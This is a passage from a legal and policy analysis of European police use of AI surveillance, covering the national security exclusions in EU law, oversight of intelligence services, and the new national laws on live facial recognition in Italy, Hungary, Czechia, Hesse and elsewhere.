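In March 2025, Parliament voted to extend the experiment to 2027 as part of a law on transport security. The Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension in April because it had too little connection with the original bill. This was a procedural ground, so the decision left open whether the software was worth keeping. The government then revived the extension in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, with an end date of 31 December 2027.

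Investigators had meanwhile been using video software for years without completing the required formalities. In November 2023 the news site Disclose revealed that police used a BriefCam program that can search recordings for a person by various characteristics. The CNIL opened an inquiry the next day. According to its *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), the Interior Ministry had used such software since 2015. A 2012 decree could have covered it, but required each service to first send the CNIL a commitment to comply and an impact assessment. The national police sent their commitment in December 2023, eight years late. The CNIL thought it likely that officers had also ignored other conditions, such as a magistrate's authorisation in each case.

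In 2022 the manufacturer added facial recognition in an update the ministry had not asked for. Gendarmes used it at least once, in an investigation after the riots of summer 2023, weeks after parliament had excluded facial recognition from the Olympic experiment. They described the function as a search for similar appearance, but an internal document suggested otherwise, and the CNIL held that the use was illegal. It told the ministry to prevent officers from switching the function on and advised it to prefer versions of the software without facial recognition.

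### Better statutes, or only a delay?

Police used drones without a legal basis until courts stopped them. Parliament then passed a statute, which it had to rewrite. In Hesse, the police already had a statute when the dispute began, but it was far too broad. The Olympic law came before the use it permitted, although officers were already analysing recordings. In all three cases, governments decided they wanted the technology and adjusted the law until courts accepted it.

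The courts arguably did their job. French police now face time limits, caps on cameras and a ban on facial recognition that did not apply in 2020. The emergency power and the municipal trial that parliament voted for are not in force. German police can no longer run unlimited analyses just because someone might commit a crime.

Critics can respond that no government gave up a technology because it lost in court. The drone rulings delayed the French police, and states that had not been parties to the German case passed laws after the ruling. The later French statute did nothing for people whom police had filmed in 2020.

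The first reading fits the evidence on drafting better. The second French law was more precise than the first, and the judges made it stricter still. It would be unfair to blame the courts for the spread of the technology, because neither constitutional court claimed that police may never use it, and whether police should have drones or Gotham was a question for parliament. But courts can only examine a statute that someone brings to them, and in all these cases campaigners, opposition politicians or unions had to do so. The spread of Gotham and the repeated attempts to extend the Olympic experiment support the critics on one point. Once a court has explained what a lawful statute looks like, other governments can copy it, and an end date does little to stop a government that wants to continue an experiment.

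How quickly a court ruled depended mainly on the procedure. The Conseil constitutionnel decided on the second drone law within five weeks of its adoption, before it took effect. The Hamburg complaint took 27 months, and police could have used the power throughout. A state that allows review before a law takes effect can therefore correct a badly drafted law on live facial recognition before police start using the technology, while other states may correct it only after years of use.

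## Uses that governments place under national security

Constitutional courts can examine a statute on intelligence work just as they examined the statutes on drones and database analysis. But the EU's GDPR, LED and AI Act do not apply to activities that safeguard national security, and none of them requires anyone to check in advance whether a government has correctly classified an activity as national security.

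### The wording of the exclusions

The exclusions rest on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Treaty does not define the term. The three laws express the exclusion in different ways:

| Provision | What it leaves out | What decides | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 2(2)(a) | Processing in the course of an activity "outside the scope of Union law"; recital 16 gives national security as an example | The activity | Not mentioned |
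| LED, Article 2(3)(a) | The same; recital 14 adds the activities of "agencies or units" that deal with national security | The activity, though the recital also points to the body | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems that anyone sells or uses "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes | The purpose | Excluded on the same terms as public bodies |

The GDPR and the LED leave the courts to decide which activities fall outside EU law. A recital cannot extend the article it explains, so the mention of "units" in the LED's recital does not by itself put everything a police counterterrorism unit does outside the Directive, though it might encourage a police force to argue otherwise.

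The AI Act's exclusion is more detailed and, for companies, broader. A security firm that runs face matching at a stadium solely for an intelligence service is exempt, just like the service itself. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion less than it appears to. It brings such a system back under the Act once police use it against crime, but under recital 24, a system sold for police work leaves the Act when someone uses it for national security, even without modifying it.

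In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou infers that companies selling AI for both national security and other uses will have to develop two versions of a system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. That seems unlikely, since a company can sell the compliant version to both kinds of customer. But she is probably right that developing a separate product just to avoid the Act would seldom be profitable.

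### The same cameras on a different day

Suppose police in a state that has passed an enabling law run live face matching at a central station to find a man wanted for murder. All the AI Act's conditions apply, from the judge's authorisation to the notices afterwards.

On Friday the interior ministry expects members of an extremist group to arrive by train. It asks the same officers to scan for them and calls the operation a national security measure. If that description is correct, none of Monday's conditions apply and the search does not appear in EU statistics, even though the officers use the same cameras and software.

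Counterterrorism is especially easy for a government to label as either law enforcement or national security. Preventing a terrorist attack is one of the AI Act's three permitted purposes, but the Court of Justice has also given terrorism as an example of a threat to national security. The better reading is that police counterterrorism remains under the Act, because its rules on terrorist threats would otherwise have almost no purpose. That argument is weaker when an intelligence service runs the operation.

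### The rulings of October 2020

The Court had considered the limits of the national security argument in four cases about phone and internet records. British law made telecom companies hand over data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. French and Belgian laws made companies keep such data about all their customers. The data show whom people contact, when and from where, but not what they say.

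Several governments argued that the EU directive on privacy in electronic communications could not apply, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security their responsibility alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, because a law that makes companies keep or transmit data regulates the companies' own processing, which the directive covers (*The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation*, 2020). In *Privacy International* (C-623/17), the Court rejected the general and indiscriminate transfer of data to security and intelligence agencies. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), decided together with another French case and a Belgian one, it rejected general retention as a preventive measure.

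The Court then allowed much of what it had just restricted, on conditions:

- A government facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present, or foreseeable, may order companies to keep everyone's data. The order must have a time limit, which the government may extend if the threat persists.
- In the same circumstances, it may have software analyse the data of all users.
- It may have companies collect data in real time only about people whom it has a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism.

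National security justifies wider powers, but in each case a court or an independent body must be able to review the measure, verify that the threat exists and make a binding decision. For real-time collection, this review must normally happen beforehand. The AI Act's national security exclusion has no equivalent check.

The judges also defined national security as concerning the essential functions of the state, the fundamental interests of society, and threats that could seriously destabilise a country or directly endanger its population. They distinguished such threats from the general and permanent risk of disturbances, even serious ones, which belong to public security. On this definition, an ordinary protest that might turn violent is a matter for the police under EU law. Vogiatzoglou objects that the distinction depends partly on timing, because a threat that was once foreseeable can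 become permanent, and the Court did not say after how long.

### Where the rulings stop

All four cases concerned duties that states had imposed on private companies. When a state collects information itself, without imposing such duties, the Court leaves the matter to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. A police force that films a square with its own cameras and runs the software on its own servers could argue that the 2020 rulings do not protect the people it films.

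A later case weakens that argument. An Austrian parliamentary committee investigating political influence over the country's domestic intelligence agency published the full name of a witness, an undercover police investigator who had asked for anonymity. No company was involved, but according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A parliamentary committee of inquiry must in principle comply* (2024), the GDPR still applied in principle, because the inquiry did not appear to be intended, as such, to safeguard national security.

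The LED's exclusion of certain activities has the same wording as the GDPR's, so a police force should not be able to avoid the LED merely because a case touches on intelligence work. But a search that police actually carry out to safeguard national security, with their own equipment, remains outside both laws.

The 2020 rulings also give defendants only limited protection. National law determines whether a court may use evidence from unlawfully retained data. EU law requires judges to disregard such evidence only if the accused cannot comment on it effectively.

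### How the exclusion entered the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only AI systems for military purposes. Two months earlier, governments had agreed a broad national security exclusion, covering public and private bodies, in their draft of a new electronic privacy regulation. That regulation never became law. Vogiatzoglou sees the draft as a response to the rulings of October 2020, and notes that the AI Act adopted the exclusion's wording almost unchanged.

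*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an Investigate Europe article, reconstructs the AI Act negotiations from more than 100 documents and from interviews with participants. According to minutes of a meeting of member states' ambassadors on 18 November 2022, the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. An anonymous source in the European Parliament called the dispute over the exclusion one of the toughest battles of the negotiations and said that Parliament had lost it.

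Governments also tried to loosen the rules inside the Act. In late November 2023, France and six other states wanted to add to the list of crimes for which the Act permits live facial recognition. A government that failed to get an offence onto the list now has some reason to describe its investigations of that offence as national security.

Governments base their case for the exclusion on the treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 repeats this and adds that national security work has its own operational needs and national rules. The argument is strong when an intelligence service analyses information it has gathered itself, because the EU may act only where the treaties give it power. It is weaker for private companies, whose products and data processing the EU already regulates.

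The campaign group Liberties coordinated a letter from more than 60 organisations asking legislators to reject a blanket exemption. Vogiatzoglou argues that the final text contradicts the Court's 2020 rulings on private companies and that the treaties, as the Court interprets them, override the text. This argument may go too far, because the Court was interpreting the scope of an existing directive, and its rulings did not oblige the EU to regulate every AI system that a company operates for a security service. If a case reaches the Court, the judges seem more likely to interpret "exclusively" and "national security" narrowly than to annul the exclusion.

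Her argument about data protection is more useful in practice. The GDPR and the LED still apply alongside the AI Act, and she thinks they cover an intelligence service's system if companies or police first collected the data in it. They certainly cover the transfer of that data to the service. Under Article 9 of the LED, police need a law that authorises them to give custody photographs to an intelligence service for its own purposes. It is less clear whether EU law also covers what the service then does with the photographs.

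Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police could now freely scan climate demonstrations if they had national security concerns. This overstates the exclusion's legal effect, because most demonstrations would not meet the Court's definition of national security. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told them that the exclusion would change little in practice because national constitutions still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Free University of Brussels, replied in effect that oversight usually begins only after the violation. Both points can be correct, so it matters who notices a false national security claim.

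### How often anyone questions the label

In their answers to the Commission, 23 of the 27 data protection supervisors said that they had never queried or ruled on a police claim that processing fell outside EU law. According to the EDPB, one supervisor had done so when an authority was modifying a database used partly for activities outside EU law. The supervisor gave an opinion and clarified that several legal frameworks applied to the database.

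Police may rarely claim that their processing falls outside the LED. But a force that decides this has no duty to tell the supervisor, who would have to learn of it from a complaint, an inspection or a leak. The figure therefore cannot show whether forces apply the exclusion correctly.

Some supervisors could not investigate a national security claim even if they heard of it. One reported that its national law excludes classified personal data from its remit when an authority processes them for national security. If the police classify a file and say it concerns national security, this supervisor may be unable to check whether that is true. Two others said they have no power over national security bodies such as the domestic and foreign intelligence services.

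Governments have not relied on the national security exclusion for every controversial use of AI. Hungary allowed facial recognition against people attending banned Pride events in 2025, which campaigners consider a breach of the AI Act. Hungary had not invoked national security at that time, according to *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability* (Tech Policy Press).

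EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* proposes that Slovenia define national security uses of AI narrowly and separate them from crime-fighting. A parliament could go further and apply its law on facial recognition to every police search, whatever its purpose. Article 4(2) would not prevent this, because it leaves national security to each state.

### Who supervises intelligence services

Once a use is outside EU law, the remaining protection depends on national arrangements. In 2017, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that data protection authorities had their full powers over intelligence services in seven of the then 28 member states, limited powers in ten and none in eleven.

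FRA's *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2023) reports that the data-protection authorities in Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Lithuania lost their powers over national security when these states adapted their laws to the EU's data-protection reform. Bulgaria's government cited the reform as its justification, but the reform only allowed this change and did not require it, since Cyprus and Sweden strengthened their authorities' powers when they adapted their own laws. The Swedish authority may now order the Security Service to stop processing data or to destroy them, though it cannot give such orders to the armed forces or the signals intelligence agency.

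Many states have specialised bodies instead, and some have considerable powers:

- **France.** The Prime Minister authorises surveillance after an opinion from a commission, the CNCTR. Before 2021 the Prime Minister could override a negative opinion. Now the commission must immediately refer such a case to the Conseil d'État, which makes the final decision. FRA traces this reform to a Court of Justice ruling.
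- **Netherlands.** Since May 2018 a commission has checked the legality of ministers' authorisations before surveillance begins. If it finds one unlawful, the surveillance cannot go ahead. It also reviews permission for automated, real-time access to databases.
- **Finland.** An Intelligence Ombudsman, created in 2019, has extensive access to information and can order a service to stop unlawful surveillance. The ombudsman can even suspend a measure that a court has authorised and send it back to that court.

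The French commission issues few negative opinions, which it attributes to the services' good understanding of the law. Outsiders cannot test that explanation because the requests are secret. The commission received 48 complaints in 2021, and eight cases went on to the Conseil d'État. In Finland, people made more than 50 requests for investigation in the first three years, but the ombudsman may tell them only that an investigation has taken place. They learn about as little as someone who asks a supervisor to check a police file under Article 17 of the LED.

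Other states have much less oversight. FRA listed no specialised oversight body in nine of them: Estonia, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. Czech law provided for one from 2018, but it was still not operating in 2023 because candidates had to meet so many requirements. In Czechia, Latvia and Poland, people could complain only to a court, which is of little use to someone who does not know that an intelligence service is watching them.

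The European Convention on Human Rights has no national security exclusion, so it sets a minimum standard even for uses that governments place under national security. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights criticised the parliamentary committee that oversaw access to communications data in Bulgaria. It found that the committee's members needed no legal qualifications or experience and could not order the destruction of data.

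FRA's comparison covers intelligence services but not secret surveillance by police. If national law bars the data protection authority from national security matters and gives the intelligence overseer no power over the police, neither could supervise a police unit that scans faces in the name of national security.

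## The first national laws on live facial recognition

Police who want to use live facial recognition against crime need a national law that permits it. Italy has one, Legislative Decree 160 of 2026, which took effect on 30 September. The German state of Hesse had already amended its police law in December 2024. Hungary extended face matching to the most minor offences in 2025 without adopting the safeguards in the AI Act. Czech police used live facial recognition at Prague airport for seven years under legislation that did not meet the LED's conditions.

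### How Italy wrote its law

In September 2025 the Italian parliament passed a general law on AI that instructed the government to write rules for the police. The government wrote them as a legislative decree, which ministers adopt after parliamentary committees give an opinion. Parliament does not vote on the final text.

The Italian government sent its draft to parliament on 24 June 2026. The Senato della Repubblica's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026) contains the draft's article-by-article explanatory report. The government promised that the law would create "no Big Brother". Padella (2026) replied in *AI Act all'italiana* that ambiguities and weak controls in the police rules could undermine the European guarantees.

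On 30 July, while a committee was still considering the draft, a European Commission spokesperson said that the Commission did not want AI to monitor where people go every day in public spaces, and called such monitoring clearly prohibited (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue*, 2026). Government sources answered that Italy would continue to respect the AI Act, and the EU affairs committee of the Chamber of Deputies postponed its vote. The Italian press treated the remark as a formal rebuke. Magenta (2026) reported it under the headline *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* ("EU stops Italy on facial recognition").

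On 4 August, after the opposition had walked out, the committee approved an opinion that the "competent magistrate" should authorise live use (Cinelli, *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera*, 2026). The cabinet adopted an amended text the same day. The issue had also divided the governing parties (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia*, 2026). The decree is dated 9 September and appeared in the Official Gazette on 15 September (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026).

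The Commission commented on the Italian text 36 days after parliament received it, whereas its first letters about the content of LED laws took four years. The comment was a spokesperson's remark and had no legal force, but it came when the government could still change its draft and part of the coalition wanted changes.

### Two procedures for live searches

The June draft has one procedure for preventing harm and finding missing people, and another for criminal investigations. *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) describes several changes in the final text but mentions none to the time limits.

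Suppose police in Naples are looking for a missing child who may pass through the central station. The head of the provincial police, a provincial commander of one of the other national forces or the head of certain central services sends a reasoned request to the prosecutor's office in the district capital. The judicial authority can then authorise the search in an order that states the search's purpose, the area and the people sought. The order lasts at most 15 days but can be renewed for further periods of the same length, and the explanatory report mentions no limit on the number of renewals.

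Under the Italian rule, police may compare faces only with a database suited to that search, made up of images from existing police databases or images they obtained lawfully in their work. They may not use biometric databases created by untargeted scraping, which excludes services such as Clearview. This may go further than the AI Act. According to Solarczyk Krausová's *The EU AI Act and Criminal Justice*, the Act's rule on scraped face databases does not apply if the scraping involved no AI, and police may not know how a commercial service built its collection. The Italian rule applies whether or not AI was used.

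In a criminal investigation, the prosecutor must ask the judge for preliminary investigations, who does not direct the case, to authorise the use of live facial recognition. Police can search for a known suspect, for a fugitive who is the subject of a detention order or a sentence, or for someone they cannot name, such as an armed robber filmed by a shop camera, to find out when he next appears. Here too, the limit is 15 days, with possible renewals.

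It is less clear who decides on preventive searches. Italian prosecutors and judges both belong to the judiciary, so "judicial authority" and "magistrate" can mean either. The committee's opinion did not settle the question. Vinciguerra reports that the final text provides for a double check by prosecutor and judge, but also quotes the deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, as saying that their roles vary, partly with the urgency of the case.

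If a prosecutor alone can authorise some preventive searches, Italy can argue that this is lawful. The Commission objects to prosecutors who direct the investigation, and there may be no investigation yet when police are trying to prevent an attack. The argument weakens once police find the person, because the office that authorised the search may then prosecute them. A judge could decide preventive requests as easily as investigative ones, so the government had little to gain from leaving open whether a prosecutor can decide them alone.

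### Starting without permission

For urgent preventive searches, the Italian draft follows the AI Act's 24-hour rule. Police must tell the prosecutor before they switch the system on (a phone call is enough) and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. The judicial authority then has another 24 hours to decide.

For criminal investigations, the draft decree copies the rules on urgent phone tapping. Police have 12 hours to send their request to the prosecutor, the prosecutor has 24 hours to ask the judge to confirm it, and the judge has 48 hours to decide. The explanatory report does not specify when each period begins. If they run one after another, a judge might first hear of a search 36 hours after it began, 12 hours later than the AI Act allows. The Act applies directly, so police and prosecutors should keep to its 24-hour limit whatever the decree provides.

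If police break these rules, they must stop and delete the data, and the results cannot be used. In investigations, there is an exception for data that are themselves material evidence of a crime. The LED has no such rule excluding evidence. Excluding the results gives prosecutors their own reason to check that police followed the procedure, which a reprimand from a supervisor months later would not do.

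### Recording a crowd before any crime

The most disputed article would have let police equip cameras at stadiums, marches and other events with software that creates a face template for everyone who enters. The system would have stored the templates with people's names and, where seats were numbered, their seats. If someone then threw a flare, police could have compared a suspect's picture with the stored templates, which is retrospective rather than live identification. The system would have deleted everything after seven days.

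The government argued that this fell outside the ban because police would compare faces only after a crime. That is probably correct, since real-time identification includes the comparison as well as the filming. But creating 50,000 face templates at a football match is processing biometric data under the LED, even if police never search them. The Court of Justice does not let police take fingerprints from everyone accused of an intentional offence, so police would find it hard to show that they strictly need a template of every spectator's face.

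Padella (2026) reports in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had strong reservations about general, preventive collection of biometric data and considered it inconsistent with the AI Act. Padella says the government ignored this opinion, but press accounts of the final text suggest otherwise. Vinciguerra reports that police may keep the recordings for seven days but may not process them biometrically in advance. They can use facial recognition on them only after an offence, and only to confirm the identity of an existing suspect. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) also reports that there will be no permanent biometric archive.

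The government may have changed the article because of the Garante, the Commission or its own coalition partner, Forza Italia. The Garante's objection probably had more effect because others with political influence shared it. In Poland, the supervisor's objections to the police data law had been ignored for years.

Under the June draft, a stadium owner or event organiser could pay for the equipment and lend it to the police for free. The police would control it, but where cameras were installed would partly depend on who could afford them. The interior ministry could also write a single impact assessment for all similar systems. That is efficient for 20 football grounds with the same turnstiles, but a square used for demonstrations raises other problems, such as whether the cameras would deter people from protesting.

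### What Italy left for later

The draft leaves several technical rules to a decree of the interior minister, acting with the justice minister after consulting the Garante and the national AI authorities. These rules include how accurate live systems must be, how police will monitor them for bias, and what a request for authorisation must contain. A judge who decides on a request before that decree exists will have no official accuracy standard to compare the system with.

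The impact assessment has a similar gap. Like the AI Act, the draft requires police to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a live system. The Future of Privacy Forum expected forces to depend on the Commission's template and guidance for these assessments, but the Commission had not yet published them when the think tank's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* appeared.

After each use, the police must notify the Garante, leaving out sensitive operational details. They may report several similar uses together. The judicial authority must first approve the notice and can delay it twice, by three months each time, if secrecy requires it. The Garante could therefore learn of a search six months after it ended. The AI Act sets no deadline for these notices, so the delay does not clearly breach it. The explanatory report mentions only the Garante, although the Act requires police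 to notify the market surveillance authority as well.

The government also states twice in the explanatory report that the decree adds no obligations to those in the AI Act. This understates the decree, because the 15-day limit, the exclusion of evidence and the duty to keep unalterable logs for five years are all more specific than the Act.

Ministers defended the law by stressing human control. Sisto said that nothing is left to AI automatically and that "the machine decides nothing". The draft partly supports this. A qualified person must review results before they affect anyone's legal position, and police training must cover errors and bias. But the training has to fit within existing budgets. An officer also needs grounds for doubting the software, such as a second photograph or a witness, which reviewing the match alone doesn't provide.

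### Hungary's law against banned assemblies

On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament amended its laws on assemblies, minor offences and facial recognition within 24 hours and without public debate. The changes took effect on 15 April. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* explains how they work together. The assembly law now bans events that breach a prohibition on "depicting or promoting homosexuality", which the government presents as protecting children. Anyone who takes part in a banned event commits a minor offence and can be fined. Police can now use facial recognition to identify suspects in any minor offence, not just those punishable by custody.

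Hungary has a central register of face templates, which the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences runs. It draws on the photographs in identity cards, passports and driving licences, as well as criminal and asylum records. For ordinary requests, two of the institute's experts must independently agree on a match. For minor offences, police can use a faster procedure:

1. An officer connects directly to the institute's system and sends a picture, such as a still from police video of a march.
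2. The system turns the face into a template and returns codes for the five closest matches.
3. The officer decides which of the five may be the suspect and requests the photographs from the government database that holds them.

The procedure for the least serious offences has the weakest checks, because no expert takes part and the system appears to return five candidates even if the right person is not in the register. If police submitted the face of a visitor from Vienna, they could receive the codes of five Hungarians who look like her.

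EDRi argues that this breaches the AI Act's ban on live identification. First, the direct connection could let police identify someone while the demonstration is still going on, which would count as live use. Second, the purpose is law enforcement even if attending a banned march is formally a minor offence, because EU courts look at the nature of the offence and the penalty, and Hungary's data-protection law treats these proceedings as law enforcement. Third, none of the Act's three exceptions covers participation in a march.

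Hungarian law also makes organising a banned assembly a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, so police can use the same pictures in a criminal investigation. That maximum is far below the four years the AI Act requires for live facial recognition of suspects, and the offence is not listed in Annex II.

The first step of EDRi's argument is weaker because it relies partly on what the system could do and on the fact that Hungarian law does not forbid live use. The AI Act bans the use of live identification, not the capability, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the same device can do both live and later identification. If Hungarian police sent in their pictures two days after a march, the ban would not apply. EDRi acknowledged that it was making assumptions about police practice, and it had filed a freedom of information request to test them. It also asked the Commission's AI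 Office to obtain the facts from the Hungarian authorities.

Even if police always waited two days, the law would have trouble meeting the LED's test of strict necessity. It permits biometric searches for every minor offence, including jaywalking, regardless of how serious the offence is, but the Court of Justice requires police to consider seriousness each time. Pictures of people at a Pride march can also reveal their political opinions or sexual orientation.

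Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite the ban, and police said afterwards that they would not fine participants. That decision applied only to that march and did not change the statute. People had to decide whether to attend before police announced it, and some may have stayed at home.

### Prague airport

When the AI Act's ban took effect on 2 February 2025, Czechia had no specific law allowing police to use live facial recognition. The Prague system, already open to objection under the LED, was therefore also open to objection under the AI Act until police switched it off that August.

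An inspection ended the use, under a law that had applied since before the system was a year old. The ban alone did not end it in February. Data-protection supervisors acted against police in Prague and, before that, at Brussels Airport, contrary to the Future of Privacy Forum's report that earlier enforcement on this subject was directed only at private companies such as Clearview.

A Czech enabling law could now permit some live searches at the airport, but probably not a permanent watchlist system. Solarczyk Krausová, whose research the Czech interior ministry funded, emphasises that live recognition cannot become a standard surveillance tool. Police would need a particular target and a time limit. Moving a camera 50 metres, from a public hall to a border checkpoint, could also change which rules apply to it.

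### Hesse, Ireland and Denmark

Germany's 16 states make most of the country's police law. Hesse's amended police law allows live facial recognition to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent terrorist attacks. Police need a judge's order to use it. They began using it in the district around Frankfurt's main railway station in July 2025.

Because Germany divides police powers between the states and the federal government, Hesse's police are responsible for the streets outside the station and the Federal Police for the station itself. A wanted man who walks from the street to the platform moves from Hesse's law to federal law. A federal law on live recognition would give the Federal Police a very intrusive new power, even though their data protection supervisor still can't issue binding orders to them.

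Denmark, and in most cases Ireland, can legislate without following the AI Act's conditions. A Danish law on live recognition could cover more offences than Annex II, omit prior authorisation and require no notices to supervisors, as long as it met the LED's strict necessity condition. In practice, the main difference may be that the public learns less, because Danish police don't have to report each use under the AI Act and Denmark's figures could be missing from the European totals.

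The United Kingdom, which is outside the AI Act, is moving towards legislation after police had already adopted the technology. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new rules and an independent watchdog on 4 November. The government says that facial recognition helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. This is the strongest argument for such laws, and the EU has no comparable figure yet. But the British figure covers facial recognition in general, so it does not show how many arrests came from live cameras. It also omits how many people the software misidentified and how many of the criminals police would have found anyway.

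### The texts compared

The table gives the Italian rules from the June draft, with later changes where the press reported them. It gives the Hungarian rules for minor offences as EDRi describes them.

| Matter | Italy: prevention and missing people | Italy: criminal investigations | Hungary: minor offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Terrorist attacks, serious threats to life or safety, missing people, certain victims | Suspects, fugitives, certain victims | Identifying an unknown suspect |
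| Offences | None needed for threats and missing people | Annex II, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | All minor offences |
| Who authorises | "Judicial authority"; final text divides the role between prosecutor and judge | Judge, at the prosecutor's request | EDRi mentions no outside authorisation |
| Urgent use | Request within 24 hours, decision within another 24 | 12, 24 and 48 hours for police, prosecutor and judge | No separate rule needed |
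| Time and place | 15 days, renewable; order names the area | The same | None mentioned |
| Faces searched against | Police databases and lawfully obtained images | Databases that depend on the kind of target | Register including identity cards, passports and driving licences |
| Impact assessment | Before use | Before use | None mentioned |
| Notice to supervisor | To the Garante after use; up to six months' delay | The same | None mentioned |
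| Records | Unalterable logs, kept five years | The same | None mentioned |
| Remedy | Unlawful results unusable | Unlawful results unusable | None specific to face matching mentioned |
| Supervisor's role | Garante objected to general biometric collection; final text dropped it for events | No specific objection reported | Law passed in 24 hours |

Hungary's column lists what its law lacks, partly because the government didn't present it as an enabling law under the AI Act. If police use the system live, the law needs everything listed in the Italian columns. If they use it only on recordings, the Act requires much less, and those requirements don't apply until December 2027.

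### Faults that recur from the LED

Hesse and Italy have both avoided the most basic fault of the LED laws, which repeated a European condition and left police to apply it. Verfassungsblog had listed Italy among the states that merely copied the LED's rule on sensitive data, but Italy now has a law that specifies which officials can request a search, how long an order can last and what happens to the results.

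The Italian draft takes its list of offences from the AI Act's Annex II instead of naming the corresponding Italian crimes. The explanatory report justifies this as a way to avoid two parallel lists. It also presents the four-year minimum as an additional Italian limit, although the Act already imposes it. Some entries, such as murder, are easy to match with an Italian offence, but "environmental crime" could cover anything from illegal dumping to poisoning a river. Prosecutors and judges will have to decide which Italian offences qualify, and those in different cities may disagree. The Act requires states to specify the offences, and a list of penal code articles would have met that duty better.

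Putting technical rules in a later ministerial decree carries a second familiar risk: the public cannot easily find them. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues recommend publishing such texts in a central place before the processing starts. The risk is smaller in Italy, which puts the main limits in the decree with the force of law. But people whom the software wrongly matches should be able to read the accuracy standard, because it matters a great deal to them.

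The Italian explanatory report also does not mention any duty to tell people that police searched for them or scanned their faces. The LED has a similar weakness. A suspect who goes on trial may learn of the search from the case file, but someone whom officers stop, check and release after a false match may never find out why they stopped her, which would leave her unable to complain.

The Prague system has another fault that Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues identified. They want authorities to stop introducing new technology without a legal basis as "innovation" or as a pilot project. The Italian decree partly addresses this with rules for research, testing and cooperation with universities and companies. Outside partners may not obtain sensitive operational data or use systems trained on it, and police must own the models trained on it.

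### Safeguards the LED did not produce

Some of the new rules are stronger than anything in most LED laws. In Italian investigations, a judge must approve a live search before it begins, whereas French police can search millions of photographs in the TAJ database without a judge's approval. The supervisor must be told of every live search, even if late, but under the LED, police in some states never consulted their supervisor about risky systems. These safeguards come mainly from the AI Act, so a national legislature could not remove them.

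In the same decree, Italy also chose to make it easier to claim compensation for damage from AI systems. According to NT+ Diritto, claimants get access to technical documentation, and courts presume a causal link between a breach and the damage. The rules on access to evidence cover any claim over damage from the use of an AI system, according to the explanatory report. Someone wrongly arrested after a false match could try to rely on these rules, but courts will have to decide whether they can be used against the police as well as companies.

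This could matter more than a fine, because he would receive the money himself. But he would still need to know that the software was involved.

### Telling the Commission

The AI Act gives member states 30 days to notify the Commission of a law on live facial recognition, according to Zenner's (2024) inventory of their tasks under the Act. Italy's cabinet gave its decree final approval on 4 August, but the decree is dated 9 September. Counted from the later date, the deadline was 9 October, nine days after police could start using their new power. The Commission can therefore receive a law after police have begun to apply it.

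The Act does not oblige the Commission to publish the laws it receives, so anyone who wants to know which member states permit live recognition has to search 27 official gazettes, as well as those of the German federal states. The LED had the same problem. A public list with links to each law would cost little and would let journalists, lawyers and neighbouring parliaments compare the texts as soon as they appeared.

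Italy's law is too recent for there to be evidence of its effects. McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*, reported the start of live recognition on 1 October, while the EU's fundamental rights agency was following concerns about privacy and surveillance. Figures for 2026 can therefore cover three months at most. The most informative number in the first annual reports will be how many requests judges refused. If they refused none, it could be because police ask only when they have good reason, or because judges approve every request. The reports will need to include some account of individual cases for readers to tell which.

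## Who will supervise police AI

Police must report each live use of facial recognition to two supervisors, the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority. Every member state has had a data protection authority for years. States had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act, but at least 21 of the 27 had not finished by then.

Market surveillance comes from product-safety law. Inspectors check toys or machines already on sale and can order dangerous ones off the market. The AI Act extends this system to software and to the public bodies that use it, so an authority used to dealing with manufacturers may have to deal with a police force.

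### The choice under Article 74(8)

A state can appoint almost any public authority to supervise much of the AI on the market. But according to the European Commission's *Article 74*, for high-risk systems in policing, border control, the courts and elections, it must appoint either its data protection authority or another body that it designates under the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the LED.

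Besides being free from instructions, the authority must choose its own staff and have a separate public budget. Its members need relevant experience, particularly in data protection. A government can dismiss them early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the requirements of the job. Few market regulators were set up under these conditions.

Market surveillance must not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. A supervisor may test face-matching software but may not overrule the judge who authorised a search using it.

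If a state appoints no supervisor, the Commission's AI Office will not take over. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the office supervises some systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but not those that police or border guards use. If a force bought a chatbot to summarise witness statements, the national authority would have to supervise it.

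### What the supervisor may demand

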